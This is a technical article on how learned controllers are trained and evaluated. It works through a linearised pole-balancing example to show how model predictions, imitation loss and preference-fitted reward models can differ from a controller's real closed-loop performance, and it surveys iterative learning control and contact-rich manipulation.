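# How Learned Controllers Fail When Models Are Linearised, Demonstrations Are Poor and Preferences Are Inconsistent

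## How controllers are learned and how their quality is measured

A controller is a rule that takes the observed state of a system and returns the next action. Thermostats, cruise control and autopilots all contain one. Engineers traditionally derived these rules by hand from equations. A learned controller instead comes from optimisation, in which a computer adjusts the rule's parameters until some number, computed from data or from a model of the machine, stops improving. Machine-learning researchers call a controller a policy and write it $\pi$. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) uses the two words interchangeably.

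Training usually optimises a measure that is easier to compute than the outcome the designer wants. For example, the designer may want a robot that stays on its feet, while training reduces prediction error or disagreement with an expert. A controller can do well on these measures and still fail to keep the robot upright.

### A pole on a cart

The standard small example is a pole standing on a cart. A hinge without a motor joins the two, the cart runs along a frictionless track, and the controller can only push the cart. Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* documents a widely used simulated version. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Each action pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force. An episode starts with all four state values close to zero and ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, the cart moves more than 2.4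 units from the middle, or 500 steps have passed. Every step earns a reward of 1.

What a push does depends on how the pole is leaning at that moment. A dynamics model is a function that predicts the result. Schoellig and colleagues write the true dynamics as $x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k,w_k)$, where $x_k$ is the state at step $k$, $u_k$ the action and $w_k$ a disturbance, such as a draught. (Control engineers write $x$ and $u$ for state and action, machine-learning researchers $s$ and $a$. Both notations appear below, each with the formulas of its own field.)

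In a feedback loop, the controller reads the state, pushes the cart, and reads the new state after the cart and pole move. Open-loop control plays back a fixed list of pushes regardless of what the pole does. *LQR*, a set of course notes from the University of Washington, explains that playback fails even when the list comes from an expert's successful run, because the same sequence of controls is unlikely to produce exactly the same motion twice on a real system. Gupta (2023) writes in *Robotics* that feedback allows a controller to correct for modelling errors and disturbances.

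Feedback also has a less convenient effect. Each action helps to determine the next state, so a controller's own habits decide which states it will have to deal with. One that pushes a little late will spend its time at larger angles than one that pushes promptly. Any honest measure of quality has to take this into account, and the usual one does. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, define the total cost of running a controller $\pi$ for $T$ steps as

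$$J(\pi)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi^t}\big[C_\pi(s)\big]=T\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi}\big[C_\pi(s)\big].$$

Here $C_\pi(s)$ is the expected immediate cost of the action that $\pi$ chooses in state $s$, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. The distribution of states at step $t$, when $\pi$ has chosen all the earlier actions, is $d_\pi^t$, and $d_\pi$ is the average of these distributions over the $T$ steps. For the pole, the cost could be 1 for each step, out of 500, on which the pole is already down. $J(\pi)$ is then the expected number of such steps, and a perfect controller scores 0.

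$J(\pi)$ is the closed-loop performance of the controller. A total reward or a success rate would also work, provided it is measured with the controller running. $\pi$ enters the formula twice, through the cost and through the states. When the dynamics are unknown, nobody can calculate $d_\pi$, and the only way to sample it is to run the controller, which on a physical machine takes time and sometimes breaks the machine. Designers therefore train against a surrogate measure, a number used in place of $J(\pi)$. There are three common ways to get one.

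### Optimising against a model

Given a dynamics model $\hat f$, a designer can search for the controller that would cost least if the model were true, and never touch the cart. The model may come from physics or from data. For a model learned from data, a common training objective is the mean squared error of its one-step predictions,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=0}^{N-1}\big\|x_{j+1}-\hat f(x_j,u_j)\big\|^2,$$

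where the data are $N$ recorded transitions, each consisting of a state $x_j$, the action $u_j$ and the state $x_{j+1}$ that followed.

For most models the search for the best controller is hard. It has an exact and cheap solution in one special case, the linear quadratic regulator (LQR). UW CTRL's *Linear Quadratic Regulator*, a chapter of an online course, explains the name through the assumptions. The dynamics are linear, $x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t$. The cost is quadratic. And the task is to regulate, which means to drive the state to zero and hold it there. For the pole, $x_t$ holds the four departures from a centred, motionless cart with the pole upright and still, and $u_t$ is a force of any size (not one of two fixed pushes). The matrix $A$ gives the effect of the present state on the next one, and $B$ the effect of the force. The cost over $T$ steps is

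$$x_T^\top Q_T x_T+\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(x_t^\top Qx_t+u_t^\top Ru_t\big).$$

The symmetric matrix $Q$ sets the penalty for each departure from zero, $Q_T$ sets that penalty at the final step, and $R$ sets the penalty for effort. $Q$ may leave some departures unpenalised. For example, someone who wants the pole upright and does not mind where the cart ends up can give the cart's position no weight. But $R$ must penalise every nonzero force, because otherwise the best controller might use unlimited force.

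The solution works backwards from the last step. Suppose the lowest achievable cost from step $t+1$ onwards is a quadratic, $x^\top P_{t+1}x$. Then the cost from step $t$ is a quadratic function of $u_t$, and setting its derivative to zero gives the best action:

$$u_t=-K_tx_t,\qquad K_t=(R+B^\top P_{t+1}B)^{-1}B^\top P_{t+1}A,$$

$$P_t=Q+A^\top P_{t+1}A-A^\top P_{t+1}BK_t,\qquad P_T=Q_T.$$

For the pole, the gain $K_t$ is a row of four numbers that converts the four readings into one force. The matrix $P_t$ is used to compute the cost. A run that starts from state $x_0$ should have a total cost of $x_0^\top P_0x_0$, which can be calculated before the cart moves.

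A real pole has nonlinear dynamics, so the designer first has to linearise them, replacing them with a first-order approximation around a chosen state and action. For a simple pendulum near the upright position, this means replacing $\sin\varphi$ with $\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the angle from upright. Iterative LQR (iLQR) linearises along the whole current trajectory, solves the resulting LQR problem, simulates the full nonlinear model under the new controls, and repeats the process with the simulated trajectory.

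This route has two easily confused surrogate measures, the model's prediction error and the cost that the model predicts for the finished controller. Both stand in for a closed-loop quantity, the cost that the controller actually incurs on the cart.

### Copying demonstrations

Suppose instead that somebody can already balance the pole, with a joystick perhaps. A demonstration is a record of the states they met and the action they took in each. Behaviour cloning turns such records into an ordinary supervised learning problem, with the state as the input and the expert's action as the correct answer. Let $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ be the probability that a controller with parameters $\theta$ gives to action $a$ in state $s$. As the survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes, training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrated actions,

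$$L_{\mathrm{BC}}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\pi_\theta(a_i\mid s_i),$$

over $N$ recorded pairs $(s_i,a_i)$. With two possible pushes this is plain classification. If the action is a continuous force and the controller's output is a normal distribution of fixed width, minimising this loss is equivalent to minimising the mean squared difference between the controller's force and the expert's.

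The expert can be another controller instead of a person. Schoellig and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which a slow controller, which solves a planning problem at every step, generates data offline. A neural network then learns to reproduce the controller's outputs at much higher speed.

This loss includes neither a dynamics model nor a cost. Ross and colleagues point out that the learner may never observe the true cost $C$, so it minimises what they call a surrogate loss $\ell(s,\pi)$, which measures how far $\pi$ departs from the expert in state $s$. The surrogate measure here is the imitation error on recorded states. The closed-loop measure is again $J(\pi)$ or, more often in robotics, the share of attempts that succeed.

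### Fitting a reward model to preferences

Some behaviour is hard to demonstrate and hard to express as a formula, but people recognise it when they see it. For such cases, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had people compare pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot, a simple cart-pole or an Atari game. The person picks the better clip, calls a tie, or declines to compare them, which excludes the pair from the data. Each recorded choice or tie is a preference label.

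A reward model $\hat r(s,a)$ assigns a score to each state and action. Write $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ for the two clips and $\hat R(\sigma)$ for the sum of $\hat r$ over all the steps of a clip. The Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate players from the results of their games, connects scores to choices:

$$\hat P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2]=\frac{\exp\hat R(\sigma^1)}{\exp\hat R(\sigma^1)+\exp\hat R(\sigma^2)}.$$

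The left-hand side is the predicted probability that the person prefers $\sigma^1$. Divide it by the probability of the opposite choice, take the logarithm, and what remains is $\hat R(\sigma^1)-\hat R(\sigma^2)$: the log-odds equal the difference in reward. Equal totals give a 50 per cent chance, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a lead of 3 gives 95 per cent. Training picks the $\hat r$ that minimises the cross-entropy loss

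$$-\sum_{(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,\mu)}\Big(\mu(1)\log\hat P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2]+\mu(2)\log\hat P[\sigma^2\succ\sigma^1]\Big),$$

where $\mu(1)$ is 1 if the person chose the first clip, 0 if they chose the second and one half for a tie, and $\mu(2)=1-\mu(1)$. The recipe has lasted: *PrefMoE* (2026) sets out the same probability model and the same loss as its starting point.

The formula depends only on the difference in total reward between clips, so when clips are of equal length, the data cannot determine the reward's zero point. Christiano and colleagues therefore normalise the fitted reward to have a mean of zero. They also assume a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random, because people still make occasional mistakes when one clip is far better than the other.

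Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm uses trial and error to search for the controller with the highest total predicted reward. In Christiano and colleagues' system, people compare clips of the controller's latest behaviour while the reward model and the controller are still training.

The surrogate measures are the preference loss (or preference accuracy, the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred clip higher) and the controller's predicted reward. The closed-loop quantity is how well the controller behaves by the standard the person had in mind. Nobody can measure this directly, so Christiano and colleagues evaluate controllers in two ways. On benchmark tasks, they hide the simulator's own reward from the learner and use it afterwards to score the result. The same hidden reward can also supply preference labels, through a simulated person who always prefers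 the clip that earned more. New tasks have no such reward, so a human has to watch the controller and judge its behaviour.

### Two averages over different states

Behaviour cloning gives the clearest view of how a surrogate measure can part from $J(\pi)$. Make the most generous assumption available, that the training loss is the true cost, so that $C_\pi(s)=\ell(s,\pi)$. Let $d_D$ be the distribution of states in the dataset. Then

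$$\underbrace{\frac{J(\pi)}{T}}_{\text{cost per step when running}}-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_D}\big[\ell(s,\pi)\big]}_{\text{loss on the dataset}}=\sum_s\big(d_\pi(s)-d_D(s)\big)\,\ell(s,\pi),$$

with an integral in place of the sum when states are continuous. The function $\ell$ is the same throughout. All of the gap comes from the weights.

A hypothetical example shows how much a controller's loss on the dataset can differ from its loss when running. Suppose the pole is within 2 degrees of upright in 99 per cent of the recorded states, and the controller's average loss is 0.01 in those states and 0.8 in all others. Its average loss on the dataset is $0.99\times0.01+0.01\times0.8\approx0.018$. If the pole is beyond 2 degrees for 30 per cent of the time when the controller runs, the average loss per step is $0.7\times0.01+0.3\times0.8\approx0.25$, about fourteen times as much.

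The usual guarantees of supervised learning do not apply here because they assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, whatever the learner predicts. A controller's predictions alter its future inputs. Ross and colleagues contrast two optimisation problems. The conventional approach minimises the average of $\ell$ over the expert's states, whose distribution is fixed during training. The real goal is to minimise it over $d_\pi$, which changes whenever training changes $\pi$. This dependence makes the optimisation difficult even when $\ell$ itself is well behaved.

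Distribution shift is a difference between the states in the training data and the states met when the controller runs. The controller's own errors cause much of it. As *Data Quality in Imitation Learning* (2023) explains, a small error in one action changes the next state, which changes the next action, and random disturbances add to the drift. The growth of these mistakes over time is called compounding error. The way the data is recorded can also cause distribution shift. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies datasets in which every action is the expert's but the states are not a fair sample of those the expert meets. For example, if cameras in different rooms of a building record at different rates, some rooms take up a larger share of the dataset than of the expert's day. A controller trained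 on such data is fitted to the wrong mixture of states even before it makes any errors.

The other routes can also suffer from a mismatch between the training data and the states the controller visits. A learned dynamics model is fitted to transitions logged under an earlier controller, and a reward model is fitted to clips of past behaviour, but the optimised controller may visit different states. The routes differ in which part of $J(\pi)$ the surrogate replaces. The LQR prediction keeps the designer's cost but takes its states from the model. Imitation error takes its states from the dataset and replaces the cost with disagreement with the expert. Predicted reward, when the algorithm computes it on the controller's own runs, uses the states the controller actually visits but scores them with a fitted model.

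### When a controller appears well optimised

A controller can drop the pole even when its training loss and held-out loss are low and the model predicts a low cost (equivalently, a high reward) for it. Each of these results makes a controller appear well optimised.

This fault differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a flexible function memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones from the same source. The standard test for overfitting is to hold out some of the data and compare the loss on it with the training loss. Christiano and colleagues hold out a fraction $1/e$ of their comparisons, about 37 per cent, for each reward model they fit, and tune the training to keep the held-out loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

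Held-out demonstrations, however, come from $d_D$, as the training demonstrations do. A low loss on them confirms that the dataset average is low. More data from the same source makes this more certain but does not test the controller on $d_\pi$. *Physical AI* warns that low validation loss, its term for loss on held-out data, does not guarantee success at the task. LQR with matrices taken from physics has no dataset to split, and $x_0^\top P_0x_0$ is exactly right for the linear model regardless of how the real pole behaves. Held-out preference labels test a reward model on clips much like those it was fitted to, but maximising the reward can lead the controller to behaviour that nobody has compared.

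## Balancing a pole with a linearised model

For a slightly simplified pole, a pocket calculator is enough to find out where LQR's linear model and the true motion part company.

Let $\theta$ be the pole's angle from upright, in radians wherever it appears in a formula, and let $\dot\theta$ and $\ddot\theta$ be its angular velocity and acceleration. The input $u$ is the sideways acceleration of the pivot, scaled by the pole's length. The pole obeys

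$$\ddot\theta=10\sin\theta-u\cos\theta.$$

The first term is gravity tipping the pole over, and the second is the effect of moving the pivot back underneath it. (The 10 corresponds to a pole about a metre long.) The linear model around upright replaces $\sin\theta$ with $\theta$ and $\cos\theta$ with 1:

$$\ddot\theta=10\,\theta-u.$$

At 12 degrees, where the simulated Cart Pole ends an episode, the linear model overstates the effect of gravity by 0.7 per cent and that of the input by 2.2 per cent. At 60 degrees, it overstates the effect of gravity by 21 per cent (10.47 against 8.66) and that of the input by a factor of two, since $\cos 60°$ is one half. The input has less effect as the pole leans because more of the pivot's sideways movement acts along the pole instead of across it.

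### A controller that is optimal for the linear model

Take the controller $u=20\theta+d\dot\theta$ with any positive $d$. In the linear model it gives

$$\ddot\theta=-10\,\theta-d\,\dot\theta,$$

which is the equation of a spring with a damper. The angle returns to zero from every starting point.

LQR can produce this rule. With $d=7$, the rule minimises the cost $\int(9\dot\theta^2+u^2)\,dt$ for the linear model. For a run that starts at rest at angle $\theta_0$, the model predicts a cost of $70\,\theta_0^2$ and the motion $\theta(t)=\theta_0\,(5e^{-2t}-2e^{-5t})/3$, so the angle should fall to 22 per cent of its starting value after one second.

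Now put the same controller into the true equation:

$$\ddot\theta=10\sin\theta-20\,\theta\cos\theta-d\,\dot\theta\cos\theta.$$

When the pole is motionless, the last term is zero and the other two cancel where $\tan\theta=2\theta$. The upright position is one solution, and the next is at 1.166 radians, or about 66.8 degrees. The table is for a pole released at rest, with $d=7$ for the predicted costs.

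| Release angle | Initial acceleration, linear model | Initial acceleration, true pole | Predicted cost | True pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | −1.75 | −1.70 | 2.1 | returns |
| 30° | −5.24 | −4.07 | 19.2 | returns |
| 60° | −10.47 | −1.81 | 76.8 | returns |
| 66.8° | −11.66 | 0 | 95.1 | balances, unstably |
| 70° | −12.22 | +1.04 | 104.5 | falls |

At 60 degrees the pole still comes back, but its initial acceleration is less than a fifth of what the linear model predicts, because gravity cancels most of the input. Gravity contributes 8.66 outwards and the input 10.47 inwards, whereas in the linear model they contribute 10.47 outwards and 20.94 inwards.

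A pole released at rest beyond 66.8 degrees falls, whatever the value of $d$. It accelerates outwards, and it cannot turn back without first stopping, but a stationary pole at any angle between 66.8 degrees and the horizontal accelerates outwards again. A pole released at rest inside 66.8 degrees always returns, because the damping term keeps removing energy and the pole never has enough to reach the boundary. At exactly 66.8 degrees the pole could in principle stay still, but the slightest draught would send it one way or the other.

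The predicted cost shows none of this, because it is a parabola that rises smoothly through the boundary. Holding the pole at 66.8 degrees takes a constant input of 23.3, so the true cost grows by about 543 every second it stays there, against a predicted total of 95.1. From 70 degrees, the true cost exceeds the predicted total within the first fifth of a second. The LQR formulas use only the matrices $A$, $B$, $Q$ and $R$, none of which contains the angle at which the approximation stops being good.

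A different controller could recover the pole from 70 degrees. The rule $u=(10\sin\theta+10\theta+d\dot\theta)/\cos\theta$ turns the true equation into the same spring and damper at every angle short of horizontal. At 70 degrees it gives an input of 63.2, while the linear controller gives 24.4. The linear controller pushes too gently because its model overestimates the effect of a push.

### Cart position and input limits

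This calculation ignores the cart's position and any limit on its acceleration, so it makes the controller look better than it is. An input of 24.4 means a sideways acceleration of well over twice gravity, and a real track has limited length.

Suppose the input cannot exceed some limit $U$ in either direction. No controller can then recover a motionless pole once $10\sin\theta$ is larger than $U\cos\theta$, that is, once $\tan\theta>U/10$. With $U=10$ this happens at 45 degrees. The linear model, even with the limit included, puts this angle at $\theta=U/10$, which is 1 radian or 57.3 degrees, so it overestimates how far the pole can lean and still be recovered. For the controller $20\theta+d\dot\theta$, clipped at $U$, any limit below 23.3 moves the boundary inwards from 66.8 degrees to the angle where $\tan\theta=U/10$.

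Clipping the output of a finished controller is the crude way to respect a limit. Mavrogiannis warns in the lecture slides *Iterative LQR & Model Predictive Control* that constraints then "come as a surprise" and the system responds badly. The alternative is to optimise with the limits in place. *DiLQR* (Wang, Loewen and colleagues, 2025) formulates iLQR with lower and upper bounds on every input, which the algorithm respects while it computes the improvement.

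### How quickly the approximation gets worse

The error of a first-order approximation has a standard bound. Let $f$ be the dynamics, $(\bar x,\bar u)$ the operating point, and $A$ and $B$ the derivatives of $f$ there. If the second derivatives of $f$ never exceed $M$ in size between the operating point and $(x,u)$, then

$$\big\|f(x,u)-f(\bar x,\bar u)-A(x-\bar x)-B(u-\bar u)\big\|\le\frac{M}{2}\Big(\|x-\bar x\|^2+\|u-\bar u\|^2\Big).$$

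For the pole near upright, a direct calculation gives a more specific bound on the error in the acceleration, $\tfrac{5}{3}|\theta|^3+\tfrac12|u|\theta^2$. At 60 degrees with $u=20.9$, the bound is 13.4 and the actual error is 8.66.

Halving the distance from the linearisation point cuts the general error bound to a quarter, so it helps to linearise near the states the system will visit. However, the bound covers only the error in a single evaluation of the dynamics. Whether the pole falls depends on how that error compares with the margin by which the controller's correction exceeds the pole's tendency to fall, and at 60 degrees that margin was already small.

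### iLQR step by step

Mavrogiannis asks whether LQR can swing a hanging pendulum up to the top. It cannot, because the linearisation error is large at large angles. But LQR can track a known swing-up trajectory, because the pendulum then stays close to the trajectory around which the designer linearised the model. iLQR finds such a trajectory by starting from a guessed sequence of inputs and repeating the following steps.

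1. Roll out. Simulate the full nonlinear model with the current inputs $\bar u_t$, and record the states $\bar x_t$ and the total cost.
2. Linearise. At every step of that trajectory compute the derivatives $A_t$ and $B_t$, and replace the cost by a quadratic approximation. For the pole, small departures from the trajectory obey $\delta\ddot\theta=(10\cos\bar\theta+\bar u\sin\bar\theta)\,\delta\theta-\cos\bar\theta\,\delta u$. At 60 degrees the input now has its correct weight of one half.
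3. Backward pass. Run the LQR recursion from the last step to the first. It yields a feedback gain $K_t$ and a proposed change $k_t$ to the input.
4. Forward pass with a line search. Simulate the nonlinear model again with $u_t=\bar u_t+\alpha k_t+K_t(x_t-\bar x_t)$, starting with $\alpha=1$. If the cost does not fall by enough, halve $\alpha$ and try again.
5. Regularise. If no value of $\alpha$ helps, or if the backward pass has to invert a matrix that is not positive definite, add a penalty on departures from the current trajectory and repeat the backward pass. Reduce the penalty once steps start to succeed.

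Without the last two safeguards, the forward pass can "go bonkers", as Mavrogiannis puts it. As the new trajectory leaves the old one, the linearisation error grows, which makes the next inputs worse and pushes the trajectory further away. A shorter step fixes this because, by the quadratic bound, the linearisation error shrinks in proportion to $\alpha^2$, while the predicted improvement shrinks only in proportion to $\alpha$. If the derivatives are right and the predicted improvement is above zero, a short enough step will therefore improve the trajectory.

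What iLQR reaches in the end is a trajectory that small changes cannot improve. A very different trajectory may still be better.

### Which errors a line search catches

Two kinds of error can spoil the proposed step. The linearised dynamics differ from the nonlinear model, and the nonlinear model differs from the machine. Write $\hat J(u)$ for the cost of the inputs $u$ when the computer simulates the model, and $J(u)$ for their cost on the machine. An ordinary line search accepts a step if

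$$\hat J(u+\alpha\,\delta u)<\hat J(u).$$

The comparison detects linearisation error because the simulation uses the full nonlinear model. It cannot detect errors in the model itself, because it does not include the true cost $J$. If the model has the wrong mass, for example, both sides of the inequality are computed with that mass, so a step that lowers the modelled cost but raises the true cost passes the test.

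The pole is the clearest example of this. If the designer uses the linear model as the "full model", a search from 70 degrees finds no linearisation error, because linearising a linear model doesn't change it. The search also confirms a cost of 104.5 for a controller that drops the pole.

If each trial in the line search runs on the real machine, the test becomes $J(u+\alpha\,\delta u)<J(u)$. It rejects a harmful step whether the harm comes from linearisation, a wrong mass or unmodelled friction. However, it covers only the starting states and disturbances that occurred in the trials, and the trials wear out the machine. It also cannot supply a better direction, so if the model's derivatives are wrong enough, every value of $\alpha$ fails and the search stalls.

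### Real trials with a wrong model

Iterative learning control (ILC) combines real trials with the derivatives of an imperfect model. The University of Washington's *Iterative Learning Control*, another set of course notes, compares it to a new driver who has only a crude idea of how a car steers, but who steers more next time after taking a turn too wide. The notes also describe a radio-controlled car that was driven using a linearised model, where the threading of a carpet was enough to pull the car off its planned path.

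In each iteration, the designer runs the current controller on the real system and records the trajectory. The designer then adds a correction to the model at every time step, so that the model reproduces the recorded run exactly, and computes the next improvement from the corrected model. The corrections are constants, so they don't change the model's derivatives. A gradient computed from the model alone is wrong both because the model's derivatives are wrong and because they are evaluated along a trajectory that the real system would never follow. ILC removes only the second source of error. According to the notes, if the derivatives are off by at most $\varepsilon$, the gradient is off by at most a constant times $\varepsilon$, and an exact line search leads to a neighbourhood of a local optimum. In practice, the method tends to oscillate near the optimum.

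Vemula, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Iterative Learning Control*, work out how much this helps when the true system is linear. The task has a fixed starting state and a fixed number of steps. The true matrices are $A_t$ and $B_t$, and the designer has estimates $\hat A_t$ and $\hat B_t$ that are wrong by at most $\varepsilon_A$ and $\varepsilon_B$. Optimising on the misspecified model and running ILC to convergence give the gains

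$$K_t^{\text{model}}=-(R+\hat B_t^\top P_{t+1}\hat B_t)^{-1}\hat B_t^\top P_{t+1}\hat A_t,$$

$$K_t^{\text{ILC}}=-(R+\hat B_t^\top P_{t+1}B_t)^{-1}\hat B_t^\top P_{t+1}A_t,$$

with $u_t=K_tx_t$ and a separate sequence of matrices $P_t$ for each method. The true $A_t$ and $B_t$ enter the second formula through the real trials, although the designer never learns them.

The analysis makes three assumptions. The cost matrices are positive definite. The optimal controller shrinks the state by at least a fixed fraction at every step. And the matrix $B_tR^{-1}\hat B_t^\top$ has no eigenvalue with a negative real part, which with one state and one input just means that the model has the right sign for the effect of the input. (The linear model of the pole meets that condition up to 90 degrees. Past the horizontal, $\cos\theta$ changes sign, and a push that should lift the pole drives it down.)

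Under the second assumption, the extra cost of an imperfect controller is at most a constant times the sum of its squared gain errors, with later steps weighted exponentially less. This holds if the gain errors are small enough to keep the system stable. Making the gain errors ten times smaller therefore makes the bound a hundred times smaller.

The comparison is easiest to read when the model is wrong only at the first step. Up to constants, the bounds on the extra cost are

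$$(\varepsilon_A+\varepsilon_A^2+\varepsilon_B+\varepsilon_B^2)^2\ \text{ for the misspecified model,}\qquad(\varepsilon_A+\varepsilon_B)^2\ \text{ for ILC}.$$

The two expressions differ by 2 per cent when both errors are 0.01, but they are 16 and 4 when both errors are 1. When the model is wrong at every step, the errors also accumulate backwards through the recursion, and faster for the misspecified model.

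These are worst-case upper bounds, so a smaller bound for ILC does not prove that ILC performs better on any particular machine. The derivation also needs modelling errors small enough to keep the $P_t$ matrices close to the optimal ones, but ILC's advantage appears when the errors are large. For large errors, the evidence for ILC comes mainly from the experiments, all in simulation.

The first is a linear system with two state variables. Below an error of about 0.1, the extra cost of ILC was lower by a constant factor of about 400. Above that, the gap widened quickly, and the controller from the misspecified model eventually made the system unstable. Vemula and colleagues computed the ILC result from the formula for $K_t^{\text{ILC}}$ instead of running the algorithm, so the comparison leaves out any difficulty in choosing step sizes.

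The second is a pendulum whose model has the wrong mass. One method ran iLQR entirely on the wrong model, while ILC used rollouts on the true pendulum and backward passes on the wrong model. With mass errors below 0.07, the two did about equally well. As the error grew, the extra cost of the purely model-based controller climbed to about 57 and levelled off. ILC stayed close to optimal up to an error of 0.15, then also got much worse. Every run used a backtracking line search, but it did not help on the wrong model, which is what the inequality above would suggest.

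In the third experiment, a simulated quadrotor flew in wind that the model did not include. Both methods handled light wind. In strong wind, the cost rose sharply with the model-based inputs but stayed under control with ILC.

### Learning the linear models from data

ILC takes its derivatives from an existing model. *The Power of Learned Locally Linear Models for Nonlinear Policy Optimization* (Pfrommer, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2023) instead estimates them from runs of the machine, without a model of the whole system. Its algorithm runs the current controller, repeats the run with small random changes to the inputs, and uses the differences to estimate how each input affects each later state. It uses this local linear model to take one gradient step on the inputs, then estimates a new model around the new trajectory and computes new feedback gains from it.

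The guarantee requires the dynamics to have bounded first and second derivatives, the states and inputs to stay within a fixed region, and feedback to be able to stabilise the linearised system. The inputs must also be able to steer the state in every direction within a set time. Measurements may be noisy, but the system may not be subject to random disturbances. Under these conditions, the algorithm finds a controller with a gradient close to zero. The number of runs it needs grows only polynomially with the length of the task and the accuracy required, but can still grow exponentially with the time that the inputs need to steer the state. As with iLQR, the result is local, meaning that the final inputs are nearly the best possible for the dynamics linearised around their own trajectory.

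The central step of the proof extends the quadratic error bound to whole trajectories. If no input changes by more than $b$, and $b$ is small enough, the first-order prediction of every later state is wrong by at most a constant times $b^2$. For an unstable system without feedback, that constant can grow exponentially with the length of the run, but Pfrommer and colleagues show that it does not when the gains stabilise the linearised dynamics.

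Pfrommer and colleagues tested the algorithm in simulation on a pendulum swing-up and a two-dimensional quadrotor, with up to 10,000 trajectories. The version with feedback gains consistently beat the version without. On the pendulum, it also beat most of the alternatives that ran iLQR on a neural-network model of the dynamics, but the neural networks did better on the quadrotor. The researchers suspect the quadrotor result is due to their algorithm discarding its data after every iteration.

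### When feedback and relinearisation are enough

An engineer might object that nobody holds a pole at 70 degrees with gains computed for upright. Working controllers measure the state many times a second, and many also relinearise as they go. At 70 degrees the input has about a third of the effect it has when the pole is upright, so a controller that relinearised there would push harder.

Westenbroek, Levy and Fridovich-Keil (2023) give theoretical support for the objection in *Enabling Efficient, Reliable Real-World Reinforcement Learning with Approximate Physics-Based Models*. They study gradients that, like those of ILC, combine real trajectories with the derivatives of a model. Suppose the derivatives are wrong by at most $\Delta$, and a small disturbance grows by a factor of at most $\alpha$ per step while the controller is running. (This $\alpha$ is not the step length of the line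 search.) Over $T$ steps, the error in the gradient is at most a constant times $T^2\alpha^T\Delta$ if $\alpha$ is greater than 1, and a constant times $T\Delta$ if it is less than 1. In the linear model of the pole, a small lean grows about 24-fold every second when nobody touches the cart, but shrinks under $20\theta+7\dot\theta$. Feedback therefore corrects disturbances and also stops small errors in the model from growing into large errors in the improvement step.

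Westenbroek and colleagues then trained two real robots to follow a figure of eight. The model for a one-tenth-scale car left out drag, motor delay and the car's noticeable steering bias, but 2.2 minutes of driving were enough for a clear improvement. The model for a four-legged robot with 18 degrees of freedom had only three state variables, for position and heading, and training took 5.9 minutes. The theorem requires that a feedback controller designed on the model also stabilises the real machine, which is a reasonable assumption for a car on a flat floor but fails for the pole at 70 degrees.

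Experiments with walking robots support the engineer's side. In *Whole-Body Model-Predictive Control of Legged Robots with MuJoCo*, Zhang, Howell and colleagues (2025) ran iLQR on real quadrupeds and a human-sized humanoid, using a standard physics simulator as the model. The computer replanned 50 times a second, with one iLQR iteration per plan, and used the feedback gains to adjust the inputs 300 times a second. The robots walked even though the simulator unrealistically lets feet sink slightly into the floor. One quadruped also walked on its hind legs, which requires constant correction.

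Zhang and colleagues' results depended heavily on the set-up. With the simulator's default contact settings, the feet slipped in the model and the planned movements were too jerky to be safe. A stricter friction setting fixed this but doubled the time per iteration, from about 10 to about 20 milliseconds. On a humanoid trotting in place, the feedback gains improved tracking by about 30 per cent over an eight-second window, compared with applying the planned inputs directly. In the trial without them, the robot stumbled and the safety gantry had to catch it. The improvement, which they call marginal, suggests that most of the tracking performance came from frequent replanning.

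### Contact, where derivatives jump

The analysis so far assumes smooth dynamics, which a robot finger pushing a box does not have. If the finger touches the box and advances by $h$, the box moves by about $h$, but if the finger retreats by $h$, the box stays put. The derivative jumps from 0 to 1 at the point of contact, so the second derivative that the quadratic bound needs does not exist there. A linear model with slope $s$ is wrong by about $|1-s|h$ for the push and $|s|h$ for the retreat, and the larger error is always at least about $h/2$. Halving the step halves the error instead of quartering it, so the error never becomes small relative to the step.

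The usual remedy is to smooth the dynamics, so that the finger exerts a little force just before it touches. *Global Planning for Contact-Rich Manipulation via Local Smoothing of Quasi-dynamic Contact Models* (2022) explains that this averages the neighbouring kinds of contact into one linear model, which is useful for planning. In *Is Linear Feedback on Smoothed Dynamics Sufficient for Stabilizing Contact-Rich Plans?*, Shirai, Zhao and colleagues (2024) asked whether the model is also good enough for feedback.

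Two robot arms had to move a cylinder across a table. The researchers drew up 340 reference movements and computed a plan, with LQR gains around it, for each of the 82.8 per cent that their optimiser could solve. In simulation, they then shifted the cylinder's starting position by up to 2.5 centimetres in each direction and its orientation by up to 5 degrees. The plans left the cylinder an average of 4.6 centimetres from its target when played back without feedback, and 30 centimetres with LQR feedback. The feedback slightly reduced the orientation error, from 20.9 to 17.1 degrees.

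Shirai and colleagues trace the failure to the symmetry of linear models. In a linear model, if pushing by some amount moves the cylinder forward, withdrawing by the same amount moves it back. So when the cylinder has gone too far, LQR pulls the arm back, but the arm loses contact and the cylinder stays where it is. Less smoothing reduced the problem, as did optimising plans for three cylinder sizes at once, although the optimiser solved only 10.6 per cent of the three-size problems.

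These results conflict less with those from the walking robots than they seem to, because the experiments differed in two ways. Shirai and colleagues computed every gain in advance, while Zhang and colleagues relinearised 50 times a second. Gravity also keeps pressing a walking robot's feet back onto the floor, whereas nothing returns an arm to a cylinder it has let go of. The walking experiments still ran into a related difficulty. Zhang and colleagues estimated derivatives by nudging each variable in one direction and measuring the change. When they nudged in both directions and took the difference, which is normally more accurate, locomotion failed even in simulation. They suspect that the nudges pressing a foot into the floor caused the failure, but they have not confirmed this.

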